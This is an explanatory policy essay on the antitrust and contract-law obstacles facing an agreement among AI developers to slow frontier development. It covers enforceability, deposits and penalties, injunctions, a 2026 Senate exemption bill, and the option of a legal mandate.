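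The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) asked a panel of antitrust experts whether agreements to slow AI down need special protection from antitrust law. Most opposed a formal exemption but thought official guidance would help. One pointed to a long history of industries setting anticompetitive standards in the name of safety. Another cited the *Professional Engineers* case and doubted that antitrust agencies could weigh competition against other benefits. A third wanted regulation instead, arguing that developers had shown they lacked the right incentives. The Chamber is a business lobby and quoted seven anonymous answers, so the arguments are useful but don't reliably show what antitrust experts as a whole think.

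### Would a court enforce the promise?

An antitrust violation would make the contract hard to enforce. In *Kaiser Steel v. Mullins* (1982), the Supreme Court let a company that had broken a promise defend itself by arguing that the promise violated antitrust law. A developer that cheated could do the same. The sponsor might also use this argument to avoid paying the failure bonus, which is another reason it should deposit the money in advance.

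Even if the contract were lawful, its terms would have to be definite enough for a judge to recognize a breach. A promise to "slow down" or "pace responsibly" would probably be too vague. A promise not to use a new model for research for 60 days would be much better, provided the contract defines "new model", "research" and the day on which training ends.

The signers and the sponsor could sue over a breach. Members of the public generally couldn't unless the contract gave them that right, even though they would get much of the benefit. Another signer might resume racing instead of suing. The sponsor has a stronger motive to sue, but if it is a charity that loses no money when a developer cheats, it would struggle to prove damages. The contract should therefore state in advance how much a developer would owe for a breach.

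US courts enforce such a sum if it is a reasonable estimate of the loss, but not if it is a penalty meant to frighten people into compliance. A deposit large enough to deter cheating may fail this test. In the earlier example, the deposit has to exceed $4 billion if the chance of detection is 50%, and $20 billion if it is 10%. Suppose the breach would cost the other signers $3 billion in total. A court might accept the first deposit as a rough estimate of that loss, but it would probably reject the second. Better detection therefore makes a deposit easier to defend, because the deposit can be smaller. Giving the forfeited money to safety researchers would make the deposit look less like compensation.

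The sponsor could avoid some of this by spreading the success payment over monthly instalments and stopping if a developer cheated. A court is less likely to find a penalty when a company fails to earn a payment than when it forfeits its own money.

The parties could also choose English law, which is more flexible. In 2015 the UK Supreme Court upheld an £85 charge for overstaying in a free car park. The operator had lost nothing, but the court held that it had a legitimate interest in keeping spaces free. Signers have a much stronger interest in stopping a secret training run. But choosing English law wouldn't remove the antitrust problem.

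Courts usually award money instead of ordering a company to do what it promised, especially if they would have to supervise the work. They are more willing to order somebody not to do something. In *Lumley v Wagner* (1852), an English court wouldn't make an opera singer perform, but it did forbid her to sing for a rival theatre. A judge could order a developer to stop a training run in the same way. The judge might think money was a poor substitute, because a lost lead or a greater risk of disaster is hard to price. The judge would need evaluators to check that the developer had obeyed.

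Time is a bigger obstacle. A judge can issue a temporary order within days, but might hesitate to do so if the developer argued that the contract was illegal. Resolving that question could easily take longer than a 60-day wait or even a six-month slowdown.

### What officials and Congress could change

Official guidance would be the easiest step. The agencies withdrew their guidelines in December 2024, although Ferguson voted against this. They are now working on new ones, according to the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *The Prompt* (2026). The Competitive Enterprise Institute (2026), a free-market think tank, has asked them to protect joint work on AI safety. A sponsor could also ask the Justice Department for a business review letter saying whether it currently intends to challenge the sponsor's plan. Just Security, an online law journal, warns that these reviews often take months. The delay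 matters less for a contract planned well in advance than for an emergency.

An exemption would do more. The U.S. Senate's *Collaboration on Adversarial Threats and Security Risks Act* (2026), a bill that Senators Adam Schiff and Jim Banks introduced in July, would let companies agree to delay or limit the training, use or release of AI if they first notified the Justice Department in writing and named the specific risk. Eligible risks include loss of human control and AI that improves itself in dangerous ways, so the bill might cover Amodei's waiting period. An earlier version, the U.S. House of Representatives' *Amendment to Rules Committee Print 119–33* (2026), protected the exchange of information and assistance to coordinate a delay, but didn't mention agreements. The *Collaboration on Adversarial Threats and Security Risks Act One Pager* (2026) from the Office of Senator Adam Schiff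 lists Google among the bill's supporters.

The bill has two conditions that a dominant assurance contract might not meet. Companies would have to prove that they acted exclusively to reduce the risk, and that no more than an insubstantial part of the agreement served any other purpose. A plaintiff could argue that a signer wanted the bonus, or that a leading developer wanted to protect its position. Sending the bonus to independent researchers would weaken the first argument but not the second.

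The attorney general could also ask a court to block an agreement that was likely to increase the overall risk. The bill counts dangerous AI development by China as a risk, so an administration could argue that a slowdown would increase the overall risk by letting China catch up.

The table compares these options with a law that requires the slowdown directly.

| Measure | Lawsuits by federal agencies | Lawsuits by customers | Enforcing the contract |
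|---|---|---|---|
| **Official guidance** | Less likely | Still possible | Still uncertain |
| **Business review letter** | Unlikely if the letter is favourable | Still possible | Still uncertain |
| **The July bill** | Fail if the signers meet its conditions | Fail if the signers meet its conditions | Much easier |
| **A legal requirement to slow down** | No violation in obeying it | No violation in obeying it | Unnecessary for whatever the law covers |

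### If the law required a slowdown

Felstead considers a legal requirement the least likely solution in the near term but the cleanest, because companies that obey a law aren't conspiring. Amodei has proposed one, and Solender (2026) reported in *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill* that Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal were pressing for a vote on their own AI bill in September.

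Such a law would make most of the contract unnecessary. Meta couldn't refuse, no sponsor would have to pay anyone, and inspectors could demand records that a private evaluator can only request. Fines wouldn't have to match a rival's losses. But the law could take years to pass, while a contract could start as soon as everyone signed and expire when the law took effect. US law also has limited power over Chinese developers, so covering them would require a treaty or a separate agreement. If US developers wanted to go further than the law required, they would face the same antitrust problem.

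A sponsor could also use the mechanism to help pass the law. Each developer would promise to endorse a particular bill publicly if every other developer on a stated list did too, and those who signed would receive a bonus if any refused. In a 1961 case about railroads that had campaigned against truckers, the Supreme Court held that the Sherman Act doesn't prohibit rivals from lobbying together. Even the subscribers who sued in September accept that AI companies may ask for regulation. Endorsing a bill would burden a developer much less than slowing down, and a developer couldn't break the promise by secretly training a model. The list could leave out Meta, because the law would bind Meta anyway. However, officials who already suspect the companies of trying to keep out competitors are unlikely to be reassured if they learn that a sponsor offered to pay the companies for their support.
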